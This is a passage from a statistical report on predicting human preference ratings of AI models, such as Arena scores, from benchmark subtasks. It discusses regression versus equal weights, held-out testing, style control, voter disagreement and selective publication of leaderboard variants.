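Weights learned on one range of models may not apply outside it. With the weights of 4 and 0 from the example, the highest possible predicted rating is 1560, for a model with a perfect coding score, but Arena ratings have no upper limit.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested this kind of extrapolation in a related task, estimating a model's score on a full benchmark from a tenth of the questions. The researchers fitted several methods on models from the bottom 50% or 70% and tested them on the top 30%. Every method except AIPW did worse than averaging the new model's results on a random sample of questions. AIPW was not clearly better than that average, and it was among the weaker methods when the training and test models were similar.

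Newer models may also differ in how they were trained. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) repeatedly calibrated its prediction methods on the models of one period and tested them on eight models from the next, and the size of the errors varied substantially between periods. A method that compares pairs of transcripts worked well on more capable open models, but the researchers identify two further difficulties with closed frontier models: they may be trained differently, and they usually don't show their reasoning.

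In that study, one comparison of only eight models found that those that reason at length before answering were harder to predict than the others, but *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* found such models easier to predict. The two studies predict different quantities, and neither supports a general correction for reasoning models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* also found that predictions for new models were better when the training data included recent releases (p = 0.002), so a developer who fits weights should expect to collect new ratings and refit them regularly.

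### What the remedies cost

All the usual remedies restrict the weights. This adds bias, a systematic error that would remain with unlimited data, in exchange for less variance, the amount by which the weights would change with a different sample of models. de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019), in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, trace this idea back to psychologists who wanted to combine test scores to select students and employees. One result they review, by Darlington, gives the best factor by which to multiply the weight in a regression with a single predictor:

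s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − r²)/r²)/(n − 3))

Here r is the true correlation between predictor and target, and n is the number of observations. For an r of 0.7, the factor is 0.96 with 30 models, 0.87 with ten and 0.49 with four. So even with only one subtask and no collinearity, someone with four models should halve the fitted weight. (In practice nobody knows the true r, so the formula is a guide to the size of the problem more than a recipe.)

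The table shows the results of applying several remedies to the three-model example. "After" means after C's rating rises by 10 points. For the ridge and shrinkage rows, λ is 0.1 and the two columns of scores are first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The weights shown apply to the original scores.

| Method | Weight on coding | Weight on knowledge | Prediction for D | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
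| Exact fit | 8.5 | −5 | 1387.5 | 1460 |
| Coding only | 3.5 | 0 | 1454 | 1460 |
| Knowledge only | 0 | 3.47 | 1500 | 1513 |
| Non-negative weights | 3.5 | 0 | 1454 | 1460 |
| Ridge regression | 1.77 | 1.55 | 1474 | 1484 |
| Shrinkage towards equality | 1.86 | 1.63 | 1476 | 1486 |
| Equal weights | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1477 | 1487 |

Using fewer predictors gives a stable prediction but requires choosing which subtask to keep. Coding scores alone predict a rating of 1454 and knowledge scores alone predict 1500, and each fits the three known ratings to within 6 points. Choosing the subtask with the slightly better fit would again risk relying on a chance match.

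Requiring weights to be non-negative seems natural if every subtask measures something desirable, and it ensures that improving at a subtask never lowers a model's predicted rating. However, it rules out the suppressors described earlier, and the weights can still be unstable. If C's rating rises by 20 points instead of 10, all the weight moves from coding to knowledge, and the prediction for D rises from 1460 to 1526.

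Ridge regression avoids such jumps because it divides the weight between subtasks whose scores rise together. It fits the known models a little less accurately, missing their ratings by up to 4.4 points. A developer also has to choose λ, which is hard to choose reliably with so few models. If λ is too large, all the weights approach zero and every new model gets a prediction close to the average rating.

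Shrinking the weights towards equality solves that last problem. De Rooij and colleagues rewrite the regression with one weight for the sum of all the scores and a separate weight for each score's deviation from the model's average. The penalty applies only to the deviation weights, so a very large λ produces an equally weighted composite whose overall weight is still fitted to the ratings. In their example, which predicted depressive symptoms from nine scales in a questionnaire, shrinking towards equality reduced the prediction error. It is a sensible default for benchmark scores, provided that higher scores indicate better models on every subtask.

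None of these methods can make up for the lack of evidence from A, B and C about a model whose knowledge is far ahead of its coding. This is why the initial predictions for D, excluding the exact fit, range from 1454 to 1500. The equal-weights prediction is stable because it assumes the two subtasks matter equally. If voters care only about coding, it will be about 23 points too high.

### The case for equal weights

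Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued that unequal weights are rarely worthwhile when the only aim is prediction. Suppose several uncorrelated predictors are rescaled to the same standard deviation, and their true weights could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Replacing each weight with 0.5 loses an average of 1/48 of the target's variance per predictor, or about 6% for three predictors. (Wainer gives half that figure, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Because equal weights aren't estimated from the data, they also can't overfit it or be distorted by one unusual model.

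*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) says that the best weights lie on a "flat maximum", where moderate changes make little difference. If two predictors X and Y are uncorrelated, the composites X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.7, which is typical of benchmarks in different categories, the composites correlate at 0.96. Finding the right weights then gains little, and a noisy estimate of them could easily do more harm than good.

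Dawes compares equal weights with regression weights tested on people whose data wasn't used to fit them. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual outcomes for three of the data sets.

| Outcome | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
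| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression predicted clearly better than equal weights only in the largest data set, which had 78 people per predictor. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs at least 15 or 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights. By that rule, fitting weights to LiveBench's six categories would require 90 to 120 models, and fitting them to 160 benchmarks would require at least 2,400.

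Equal weighting requires knowing in advance whether a higher score on each subtask is good or bad, and putting the scores on a common scale. The predictors should also correlate positively with one another. Wainer accepts that a persistent negative weight may indicate a suppressor and deserves a closer look. Equal weights don't protect against irrelevant subtasks, so the choice of which subtasks to include still matters a great deal.

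### When fitted weights win

Statisticians have disagreed about when to use regression weights. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, went further than Dawes had in favoring simple weights, recommending regression weights only when the error is very small or there are more than 100 observations per predictor. *Simpler Isn't Better*, a later study, partly repeated their simulations with a range of conditions more plausible for social science and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It recommends ordinary regression unless there is strong prior knowledge about how the variables are related, which is rare.

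Much of the disagreement comes down to how much better the ideal weights are than equal ones. For normally distributed scores and independent models, least squares has a smaller expected error on new models than an equally weighted composite when

(1 − R²) / (1 − E²) < (n − k − 2) / (n − 3)

R is the correlation with the target that the ideal weights would give, E is the correlation that equal weights give, n is the number of models and k is the number of subtasks. The left side measures how much the ideal weights would improve on equal weights, and the right side measures how much accuracy is lost by having to estimate the weights. The table shows how many models it takes for least squares to predict better than equal weights if equal weights have a correlation of 0.85 with the arena rating.

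| Subtasks | Models needed if ideal weights reach 0.90 | Models needed if ideal weights reach 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 12 |
| 6 | 19 | 44 |
| 20 | 64 | 157 |
| 160 | 508 | 1,286 |

These requirements are lower than Dawes's rule because benchmark scores predict arena ratings better than most psychological tests predict outcomes. At correlations more typical of social science (0.50 for ideal weights and 0.45 for equal weights), six predictors would need 87 observations, or about 15 each. But the table counts independent models. If 30 models are equivalent to only 7.5 independent ones, least squares has a reasonable chance of beating equal weights with two subtasks but no chance with six.

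Fewer models can be enough when the fit includes a penalty or when equal weights match the target poorly. BenchAlign had fewer models than questions and still easily beat the unweighted score on most targets, but the unweighted score left a lot of room for improvement. In tests by Gutierrez and colleagues on larger models, the unweighted score's correlation with the helpfulness and honesty rankings was at most 0.37. Fitted weights have much less room to improve on Arena, where a sensible average often reaches a correlation of 0.8 or more across a wide range of models.

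*Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018) criticises equal weights for ignoring the data, but argues that evaluating a prediction rule matters more than fitting one. This suggests that a developer with only ten rated models and a dozen subtasks should use all the data for evaluation. The developer would choose an equally weighted composite of the subtasks without looking at the ratings, then test how well it predicts the ratings of all ten models.

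## Testing a fitted score on models it has not seen

A composite with equal weights can be tested on every rated model, because the ratings weren't used to build it. The developer fits other composites to some of the ratings, so how far their measured accuracy can be trusted depends on which models were left out of the fit and how closely those models resemble the ones included.

### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

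| Test | Held-out models | What a good result supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same models | None | The subtasks can reproduce these ratings | Enough weights to fit any ratings |
| Leave one model out | Each model in turn | The weights carry over to similar models | Close relatives of the held-out model in the fit |
| Leave one developer out | All of one developer's models, in turn | The weights carry over to an unfamiliar developer | General ability, which almost any average captures |
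| Later releases | Every model released after a cutoff date | The weights carry over to new models | Newer models being better at everything |

The first test can only rule out a composite. If the best possible weights still give scores far from the ratings, no weighted sum of these subtasks will predict the ratings well. When there are as many weights as models, the test can't rule out anything, because the fit is always exact.

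Leave-one-out testing means fitting the weights on all models but one, predicting the rating of the model left out, and repeating this for every model. Ten models give ten predictions, which makes good use of scarce data. The typical error in rating points is a safer measure of these predictions than their correlation with the actual ratings. If the subtasks are useless, the method may predict the average rating of the remaining models. Leaving out a popular model lowers that average and leaving out an unpopular one raises it, so the correlation is exactly −1. A method with a little real information could therefore have a correlation near zero.

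Leaving out one model at a time may not be enough, as an invented example shows. Developers P and Q each have three rated models. The ratings depend only on coding, except that voters like the tone of P's models, which adds 40 points to their ratings. P's models also happen to score 90 on a formatting test, while Q's score 70. A regression on coding and formatting scores attributes the 40 points to this 20-point gap and gives formatting a weight of 2, although formatting doesn't affect the ratings. Leaving out one model doesn't change the weight, because the remaining models still show the same difference between developers, and the regression predicts all six left-out ratings perfectly.

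If we leave out all three of P's models, the remaining models don't vary in formatting, so the regression can't estimate a weight for it and predicts scores for P's models that are 40 points too low. The regression fitted to all the models would predict scores that are too high for a new developer whose models format well but have an ordinary tone.

Predicting later releases is the test closest to what a developer wants to do. The developer picks a cutoff date, fits the weights using only scores and ratings that existed by then, and predicts the quality of models released later. This test can expose problems that the others miss, because users may have started asking for different things and the new models may be stronger than any in the fit. It doesn't replace leaving out all of one developer's models, because most new models come from developers whose earlier models are in the fit. The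 strictest version is to publish the predictions before the new models receive any votes.

The main weakness of the later-release test is that it tends to include few models. A correlation of 0.85 over ten later models has a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.96.

### Keeping held-out models out of every choice

A held-out model can influence the fit even if its rating isn't used. The choice of subtasks, the rescaling of their scores and the ridge penalty can all depend on the full table of models, including the held-out one.

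*One Capability or Many?* (2026) predicts scores on economic benchmarks from scores on other benchmarks. The researchers divide the models into five groups and hold out each in turn. They compute the scaling and the underlying factors from the other four groups only, and choose the regression's settings by a second round of cross-validation within those four. However, for each set of predictors, they pick the type of regression with the smallest error on the held-out models, and they warn that this makes the errors they report for the selected regressions optimistic.

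The same problem arises with a shortlist of benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* searched for five benchmarks that could predict the rest of a model's scores, and reached a median error of 3.93 points. The paper chose the five using the same table on which it measured the error, and it cautions against treating that figure as an estimate of the error for a fixed set of benchmarks on new models.

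### Baselines

A held-out error of 20 rating points could be excellent or useless, depending on what a simpler method would achieve. Four simple methods are worth testing on the same held-out models:

- The average rating of the training models, which requires no information about the new model.
- An equally weighted composite, which shows whether fitting the weights gained anything.
- The best single subtask, chosen on the training models. Choosing it on the test models would make this baseline unfairly strong.
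- Release date or model size, which shows whether the benchmark scores were needed at all. Developers of closed models rarely publish their size, so release date is often the only option.

A simple way to report the comparison is

skill = 1 − (squared error of the composite) / (squared error of the baseline)

If the composite has a typical error of 20 points and a prediction from release date has one of 22, the skill is 1 − 400/484, or 0.17. A skill of zero would mean that the composite predicted no better than release date, and a negative skill would mean that it predicted worse. With few models, it also helps to count how often the composite comes closer than the baseline. If it is closer for eight of ten models, chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 5.5% of the time.

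Comparing a method with simple baselines can change how well it appears to work. In the extrapolation test in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, comparison with the plain average score on random questions showed the weakness of the fitted methods. Gutierrez and colleagues discovered BenchAlign's failure on verbosity by comparing the method with both an unweighted score and the best single task on larger models.

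### Four sizes of Llama 2

Schaeffer and colleagues used the leave-one-out test in their study of four Llama 2 chat models. They compared the models with GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single-turn samples and 2,081 longer conversations, and at least three people scored each one on a seven-point scale. The team averaged these scores within areas, categories and subcategories of conversation, which gave 55 human scores per model to compare with the 160 benchmark scores.

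Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most of the human scores, with two kinds of exception:

| Relation to most benchmarks | Categories of human evaluation |
|---|---|
| Anticorrelated | Adversarial dishonesty, adversarial harmfulness, safety |
| Uncorrelated | Language assistance, open question answering |

The team suggests that more capable models may be easier to lead into dishonest or harmful answers, or that existing safety benchmarks are not very good. The result for open question answering surprised them, since some of their benchmarks were meant to test it.

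The exceptions probably contain less information than you would expect from the number of benchmarks. If most benchmark scores rise with model size, any category in which the larger models did worse will be negatively correlated with nearly all the benchmarks, and those correlations will all reflect the same observation about four models.

The positive correlations have the same weakness. Any two measures that rise at every step from the smallest of the four models to the largest have a Spearman correlation of exactly 1 and a Pearson correlation above one third, whatever they measure. The team reports that every human category had at least some benchmarks that correlated or anticorrelated with it, but with only four models and 160 benchmarks, that is likely by chance alone.

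A table of Pearson correlations computed from four models can have at most three nonzero singular values, and the team's table of Spearman correlations also had three. Kendall's tau compares the six pairs of models separately and isn't subject to this limit, and the team's Kendall table had four nonzero singular values.

Model size could also explain the regression's success. All four models trained on two trillion tokens of text, so the computing power used to train them increased with their size. An appendix plots both the human scores and the benchmark scores against computing power, but the regression has no baseline that uses size alone.

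A baseline that used only model size might have done about as well. If each benchmark score is a linear function of log size plus independent noise, then with 160 benchmarks, the exact fit with the smallest weights makes nearly the same prediction as a ridge regression on log size, because the noise has the same effect as the ridge penalty. The regression could therefore succeed even if the benchmarks contained no information about the models except their size.

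Two of the four tests required extrapolation, which counts in the method's favour. Leaving out the 7-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter model means predicting beyond the range of the other three, which is harder than predicting a model between two others. But one could extrapolate in the same way from the logarithm of model size.

The plots of predicted against actual scores are also easy to overrate, because each one combines many categories of conversation. If the human scores differ more between categories than between models, most points would fall near the diagonal even if each prediction were just the category's average human score over the other three models.

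The team also lists the assumption of linearity as a limit on how far the results generalise. They hope that more models and more human data would give highly predictive regressions. The most useful additions would be models of similar size from different developers, which would separate the effect of size from whatever else the benchmarks measure.

### Seven voice assistants

*Putting HUMANS first* uses a more varied set of seven voice models from five developers. Its 776 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, each talked to one model for ten minutes. A fifth of the conversations were free chat. The rest had a goal, such as booking a flight, and half of those required the model to use tools. Participants rated their overall satisfaction on a six-point scale.

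As reported earlier, the benchmark's unweighted average over 40 tasks had a correlation of 0.85 with satisfaction, with a wide interval of 0.27 to 0.98. The correlation also depends heavily on the weakest model, Ultravox, which was last on both measures. Among the other six models, the correlation is 0.72.

The researchers then fitted ridge weights to individual test items and reported a correlation of 0.98 for a selection of 100 items. They describe the procedure as leaving one model out, but the correlation doesn't measure only the held-out predictions:

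1. They fit the weights on six models.
2. They use these weights to predict the ratings of all seven models, including the six used for the fit.
3. They calculate the correlation between the seven predictions and the seven actual ratings.
4. They repeat this with each model held out in turn and average the seven correlations.

Six of the seven models in each correlation were therefore also used to fit the regression. The researchers acknowledge that this inflates the correlations and that the result isn't directly comparable with the plain benchmark's 0.85, which involved no fitting.

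We can estimate the inflation from the published ratings. A method that reproduced the six training ratings exactly and guessed their average for the seventh model would get an average correlation of 0.91 by this procedure. That is higher than the plain benchmark's 0.85, even though the method uses no information about the seventh model. The fitted weights reached 0.95 on the full benchmark and 0.98 on the 100 items, and should be judged against 0.91.

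The correlation of 0.98 is also suspicious because the ratings are noisy. Each model's average rating comes from about 110 conversations and has a standard error between 0.09 and 0.16. A perfect measure of how satisfying the models really are would have an expected correlation of about 0.97 with these ratings, so a method with a higher correlation has probably fitted some of the noise.

The test on held-out pairs described earlier is fairer because it excludes the models used for fitting. In that test, fitting weights to the 100 selected items raised pairwise accuracy from 82.8% to 88.3%, a gain of only 1.2 pairs out of 21. With ten selected items, the fitted weights did slightly worse than the unweighted scores (79.7% versus 80.9%).

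The reported standard errors for these accuracies are only about 0.3 percentage points for the 100 items. They measure how much the result changed when the researchers repeated the analysis with 100 random seeds. Every repetition used the same seven models, so the standard errors don't measure how well the method would work on other models.

The researchers also used information about the test models to choose the items. They selected the 100 items using the benchmark results of all 18 models in their collection, including the seven with human ratings. This is a less serious problem than using the ratings themselves, but nobody would have a new model's results when choosing which items to run on it. They also chose 100 as the best number of items by comparing several sizes on the same models.

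The plain benchmark ordered four pairs of models wrongly, and in each it ranked an OpenAI model below another developer's model that users liked less. It ranked GPT-4o-audio below Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Omni, and GPT-4o mini below Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral.

Three of the seven models came from OpenAI. When one of them is left out, the regression is still fitted to the other two, so it can give more weight to items on which OpenAI's models do well. Those weights might reflect what users value or just which models are OpenAI's. A simple bonus for the developer wouldn't fit all three, though, because GPT-4o-mini-audio was less popular than its benchmark score would suggest. Leaving out all the OpenAI models would help to distinguish these explanations, but only four models would remain for the fit.

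### Voice models that benchmarks predicted poorly

An earlier study of voice models, *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025), found a much weaker relation. Its 484 paid participants cast 7,500 votes on six systems that take speech and answer in text, with 500 votes for each of the 15 pairs. Participants asked one question, read two anonymous answers and picked the better one, much as Arena users do.

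None of the 20 benchmarks in the study had a Spearman correlation above 0.49 or a Kendall's tau above 0.33 with the voters' ranking. A tau of 0.33 means that the best benchmark ordered only 10 of the 15 pairs of models as voters did.

Voters' favorite system was a pipeline in which Whisper transcribed the speech and Llama 3 8B responded to the transcript. But on every type of task in the benchmarks, at least one model that processed audio directly beat it. GPT-4o came first on 6 of the 14 types.

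Li and colleagues found a plausible reason, which is that most of the questions people asked could be answered from the words alone. Many of the benchmarks also test whether a model understands the speaker's tone or identity. Participants often explained their votes by how detailed or helpful the text was. Some also disliked answers in the wrong language, which certain multilingual models gave.

To test whether benchmarks predict preferences better in combination, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted which of two models a voter would prefer from the differences between the models' benchmark scores. They first removed 15 benchmarks that the others could largely predict, to reduce collinearity. The benchmark differences alone explained 30% of the variation in preference (a marginal R² of 0.30). When the regression also included a separate popularity level for each model, it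 explained 99%.

The 99% is no use for prediction, because nobody yet knows how popular a new model will be. The 30% comes from the weakest of the four tests, since the team fitted and evaluated the regression on the same six models. A low figure even on those models suggests that these benchmarks would have predicted new models poorly too, at least with this kind of regression.

The individual weights give more reason for doubt. The largest positive weight, 0.314, is on a benchmark that tests how well models guess a speaker's age, and every model scored below chance on it. Li and colleagues suspect that this weight reflects systematic biases in the models' behaviour rather than a difference in ability. The other significant positive weight, 0.167, fits the pipeline's success much better, because it is on a set of questions about recorded speech that a model could answer from a transcript.

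The two studies don't show that benchmarks became good predictors in the time between them. We can't compare the R² of 0.30 with the square of the 0.85 in *Putting HUMANS first*, because the first concerns votes between pairs of models and the second concerns average ratings. The single-benchmark correlation of 0.49 is a little easier to compare. With six models, its approximate interval is −0.53 to 0.93, which overlaps widely with the interval of 0.27 to 0.98 for the seven newer models.

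The studies also differed in ways that should affect the result. Li and colleagues had voters judge only the six best of nine systems, which narrows the range of quality and tends to lower correlations. Their participants judged single text answers, whereas participants in the later study held spoken conversations and often had a task to complete. The later benchmark tested some of the same abilities, including dialogue, instruction following and tool use. Weights that work in one of these situations may well fail in the other, even for the same models.

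### Held-out developers and later releases

None of these three studies of human ratings held out all of a developer's models or tested the fit on later releases. Those tests have been done for a related problem, predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. This is probably easier than predicting votes, since benchmark questions stay the same while users change what they ask.

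*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compares several ways of choosing a few benchmarks from which to predict the rest, using a linear formula based on the correlations among earlier models. When Smola held out each family of related models in turn, the predictions were usually less accurate than for models held out at random, but the best selection methods stayed the best.

The same paper has an example of how misleading the fit can be. For five chosen benchmarks, the table compares the R² expected if the estimated correlations were exact with the R² reached on held-out models.

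| Data | Expected R² | R² on held-out models |
|---|---|---|
| 5,452 models on 57 MMLU subjects, no missing scores | 0.921 | 0.920 |
| 83 models on 49 benchmarks, about a third of scores available | 0.756 | −0.085 |

Guessing each benchmark's average over the training models would give an R² of zero, so the predictions in the second row were slightly worse than that. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. A table of Arena ratings and public benchmark scores is likely to resemble the second row's data more than the first's.

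Smola also split several collections by date, using older models to choose the benchmarks and newer ones to test them. If newer models are better at everything, a method gets a high R² relative to the older models' average just by predicting that the newer ones will beat it. On one collection, a simple method had the highest R² by this measure, but its lead disappeared when Smola measured R² against the newer models' own average. Anyone predicting Arena ratings would face the same problem, so release date should be one of the baselines.

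*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* reports a stricter test, which predicts each model's scores using only models released before it. The test covers 27 models released from early 2025, after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, until the release of GPT-5.1. This period was chosen before any errors were examined. For the typical model, the median error was 9.20 points with one of its scores known, 4.83 points with five and 2.57 points with ten.

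That improvement comes partly from counting the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, the median of the 25 errors is the third smallest of the 15 errors on unknown scores, which is a poor measure of the typical prediction error. With five known scores, it is the eighth smallest of 20. The figure for one known score, 9.20 points, is the largest and the least affected.

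*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) used ridge regression to predict the scores of models that process images and text on each of four benchmarks from their scores on 13 or 14 others. To test how many models a fit needs, the researchers varied the number of training models and averaged the errors over 30 random splits. With one training model, the average error on the remaining models was between 0.11 and 0.21, depending on the benchmark. It fell to between 0.04 and 0.10 with the largest training sets, but using more than 64 models helped little.

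The splits were random, so the training set could include close relatives of the test models. Even so, the curve had not levelled off at four to seven models, the number with human ratings in the studies above. A developer who can collect ratings for 30 models could draw the same kind of curve for user preference by fitting the weights on 5, 10 and 20 of them and measuring the error on the rest. Rating more models should help if the error is still falling at 20, but probably won't if it has levelled off above the error of an equally weighted composite.

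## Whether user votes stand for quality in real use

A composite that passed every test in the previous section would predict user votes well. A company that wants a model to fix its software or check its contracts also needs evidence that the models people vote for do that work well.

### Length, formatting and tone

People who ask a chatbot a question often don't know the answer. They can see at once which of two replies is longer, neater or friendlier, but finding out which is correct takes effort. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

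LMSYS, in *Does style matter?* (2024), introduced a correction called style control, which adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley-Terry regression:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))

As before, a and b are the models' strengths. The values z₁ to z₄ are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of lists, headers and pieces of bold text. The program estimates the strengths and the coefficients g₁ to g₄ together from the votes.

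Each difference is A's count minus B's, divided by the sum of the two. A gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore comes to 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then normalises the differences so that the coefficients are comparable. If it does this by dividing by the standard deviation, as is usual, the coefficients convert to Arena points as follows.

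| Style feature | Coefficient | Arena points per standard deviation | Coefficient without length in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

In 2024, an answer one standard deviation longer gained the equivalent of a 43-point lead, which raises an even chance of winning to 56%. In the regression by Fradkin and colleagues, ten points on the Artificial Analysis index corresponded to about the same advantage. Lists look much more important in the last column because longer answers tend to contain more of them.

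The correction moved some models a long way. These are their overall ranks in August 2024, some of them shared.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when the ranking controlled for formatting but only two when it controlled for length, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. The change in a model's rating depends on both the coefficient and how much the model's style differs from its opponents'. Opus presumably used much less formatting than its opponents but wrote answers of fairly ordinary length.

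Style control adjusts only for the aspects of style that it measures. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended it to emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, but a model could still win votes by habitually agreeing with the user.

The correction for length can also remove some of the quality. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better. The regression estimates the value of length partly from contests between the same two models in which the lengths differ. If models write more on questions they understand well, some of the 43 points reflect that understanding, and the correction penalises thorough models for it. More votes wouldn't solve this, but a randomised trial could, for example by showing voters the same content at two lengths. LMSYS named randomised trials as a next step.

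### Who votes, and about what

Style control also doesn't correct for which questions users choose to ask. Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's early prompts into 600 topics, the largest of which held about 1% of them. Prompts this varied can still be unrepresentative of real use. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, which fits the technical slant that Ni and colleagues found in Arena's prompts.

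A model's rating can depend heavily on the mix of topics in the prompts. In a small test by Chiang and colleagues with an AI judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B Chat about 97% of the time on requests to program a game and 53% of the time on film recommendations. If prompts were split evenly between the two kinds, GPT-4 would win 75% of its contests and lead by 191 rating points. With the same models and the same voter tastes, but only a tenth of prompts about programming, it would win 58% and lead by 53 points.

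Users' tastes also differ, and Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tried to measure by how much in *Personalized Benchmarking*. They used a public set of Arena votes from 2023 with 13,383 users and 20 models. For each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, they ranked the models by that user's votes alone and compared the result with the ranking from everyone's votes. The average Spearman correlation was 0.43 using Elo ratings and 0.04 using Bradley-Terry. They conclude that many users' preferences differ fundamentally from the consensus.

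Much of that gap could be noise. The average user in the study had 59 queries, and each vote compares two of the 20 models, so each model appears in about six contests per user. That is too few to rank the models reliably, so even a user who agreed exactly with the aggregate would produce a different ranking.

A rough calculation shows how different. Suppose the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 120 points, which seems reasonable for a field that ran from GPT-4 down to small open models. Their true win rates then have a standard deviation of about 0.15. With n contests per model, chance adds a variance of about 0.23/n to the observed win rates, so the expected correlation is

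0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.23/n)

| Votes by one user | Contests per model | Expected correlation with no difference in taste |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.53 |
| 59 | 5.9 | 0.60 |
| 380 | 38 | 0.89 |

Most users in the study probably had fewer than the average of 59 votes, because a few very active ones (up to 380) pull it up. If 40 is typical, noise would limit the correlation to about 0.53 even for users who shared the aggregate's preferences, and ties would lower it somewhat further. Dividing the observed 0.43 by 0.53 suggests that a typical user's true preferences correlate at about 0.8 with the aggregate, which leaves room for real disagreement, but far less than 0.43 suggests. Gârbacea and colleagues test their averages against a correlation of zero, but comparing them with simulated voters who all share the aggregate's preferences would be more informative.

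The 0.04 probably reflects the method more than the voters, since the same votes gave 0.43 under Elo. A model that has won all its contests has no finite Bradley-Terry strength, because a higher strength always fits the votes better. With two or three contests per model, an evenly matched model wins or loses all of them between a quarter and half of the time. The program then reports extreme values that depend on when it stops or how it penalises large numbers. Elo avoids this because each contest moves a rating by at most 32 points here. Gârbacea and colleagues instead interpret the difference as a sign that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual taste.

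They also report that a user's topics and writing style help to predict which models that user prefers. This is plausible because win rates depend strongly on the topic. But their regression has 778 inputs and at most 115 users, so it has the same shortage of data that makes weights fitted to a few models unreliable.

### Two electorates with the same votes

Important disagreements among voters can stay hidden even with unlimited votes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues) gives a hypothetical example in which two groups of voters choose among six models, a to f.

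In the first group, 60% of voters rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. So in every pair, the model with the earlier letter wins by 60% to 40%.

The second group has ten blocs of equal size, each with a different ranking. Half of the voters rank a first, 30% rank b first and 20% rank c first. Every voter ranks f fourth. Yet in each of the fifteen pairs, voters again prefer the earlier letter by 60 to 40.

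Bradley-Terry gives both groups the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f because it uses only the results for pairs. This ranking works well for the second group, since everyone's favourite is in the top three. For 40% of voters in the first group, the top three are the three models they like least. A leaderboard that put f near the top would serve those voters much better.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose local stability, a standard from the theory of elections. A top three is locally stable unless more than a third of voters prefer the same outside model to all three of its members. In the first group, 40% prefer f to all of a, b and c, so the ranking fails. In experiments based on Arena data, they found that Bradley-Terry rankings can fail in the same way, while their own method came much closer to meeting the standard.

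The method's mathematical guarantee limits the share of dissatisfied users to roughly 16/k for a list of the top k models, so it guarantees nothing unless k is above 16. The method did far better than that in the experiments. It also requires several comparisons from the same user, because vote totals for each pair of models can't distinguish the two electorates.

A company is in a similar position to the 40%. If its staff mostly need one kind of help, the majority preference on Arena may be irrelevant to them, even if Arena measures it precisely.

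### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Developers pay attention to the leaderboard, though the problems described so far would arise even if they didn't. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclose this.

Singh and colleagues found that some developers could test many unreleased variants at once and publish only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard and Google tested 10. Academic laboratories tested none, and Singh and colleagues suspect that nobody had told these laboratories they could.

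Choosing the highest score from several variants of a model inflates its rating even if the variants are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of ten is on average 15 points too high, and the highest of 27 is about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues showed how noisy the ratings are by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. With margins of error of about ±21 points, two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is not unusual.

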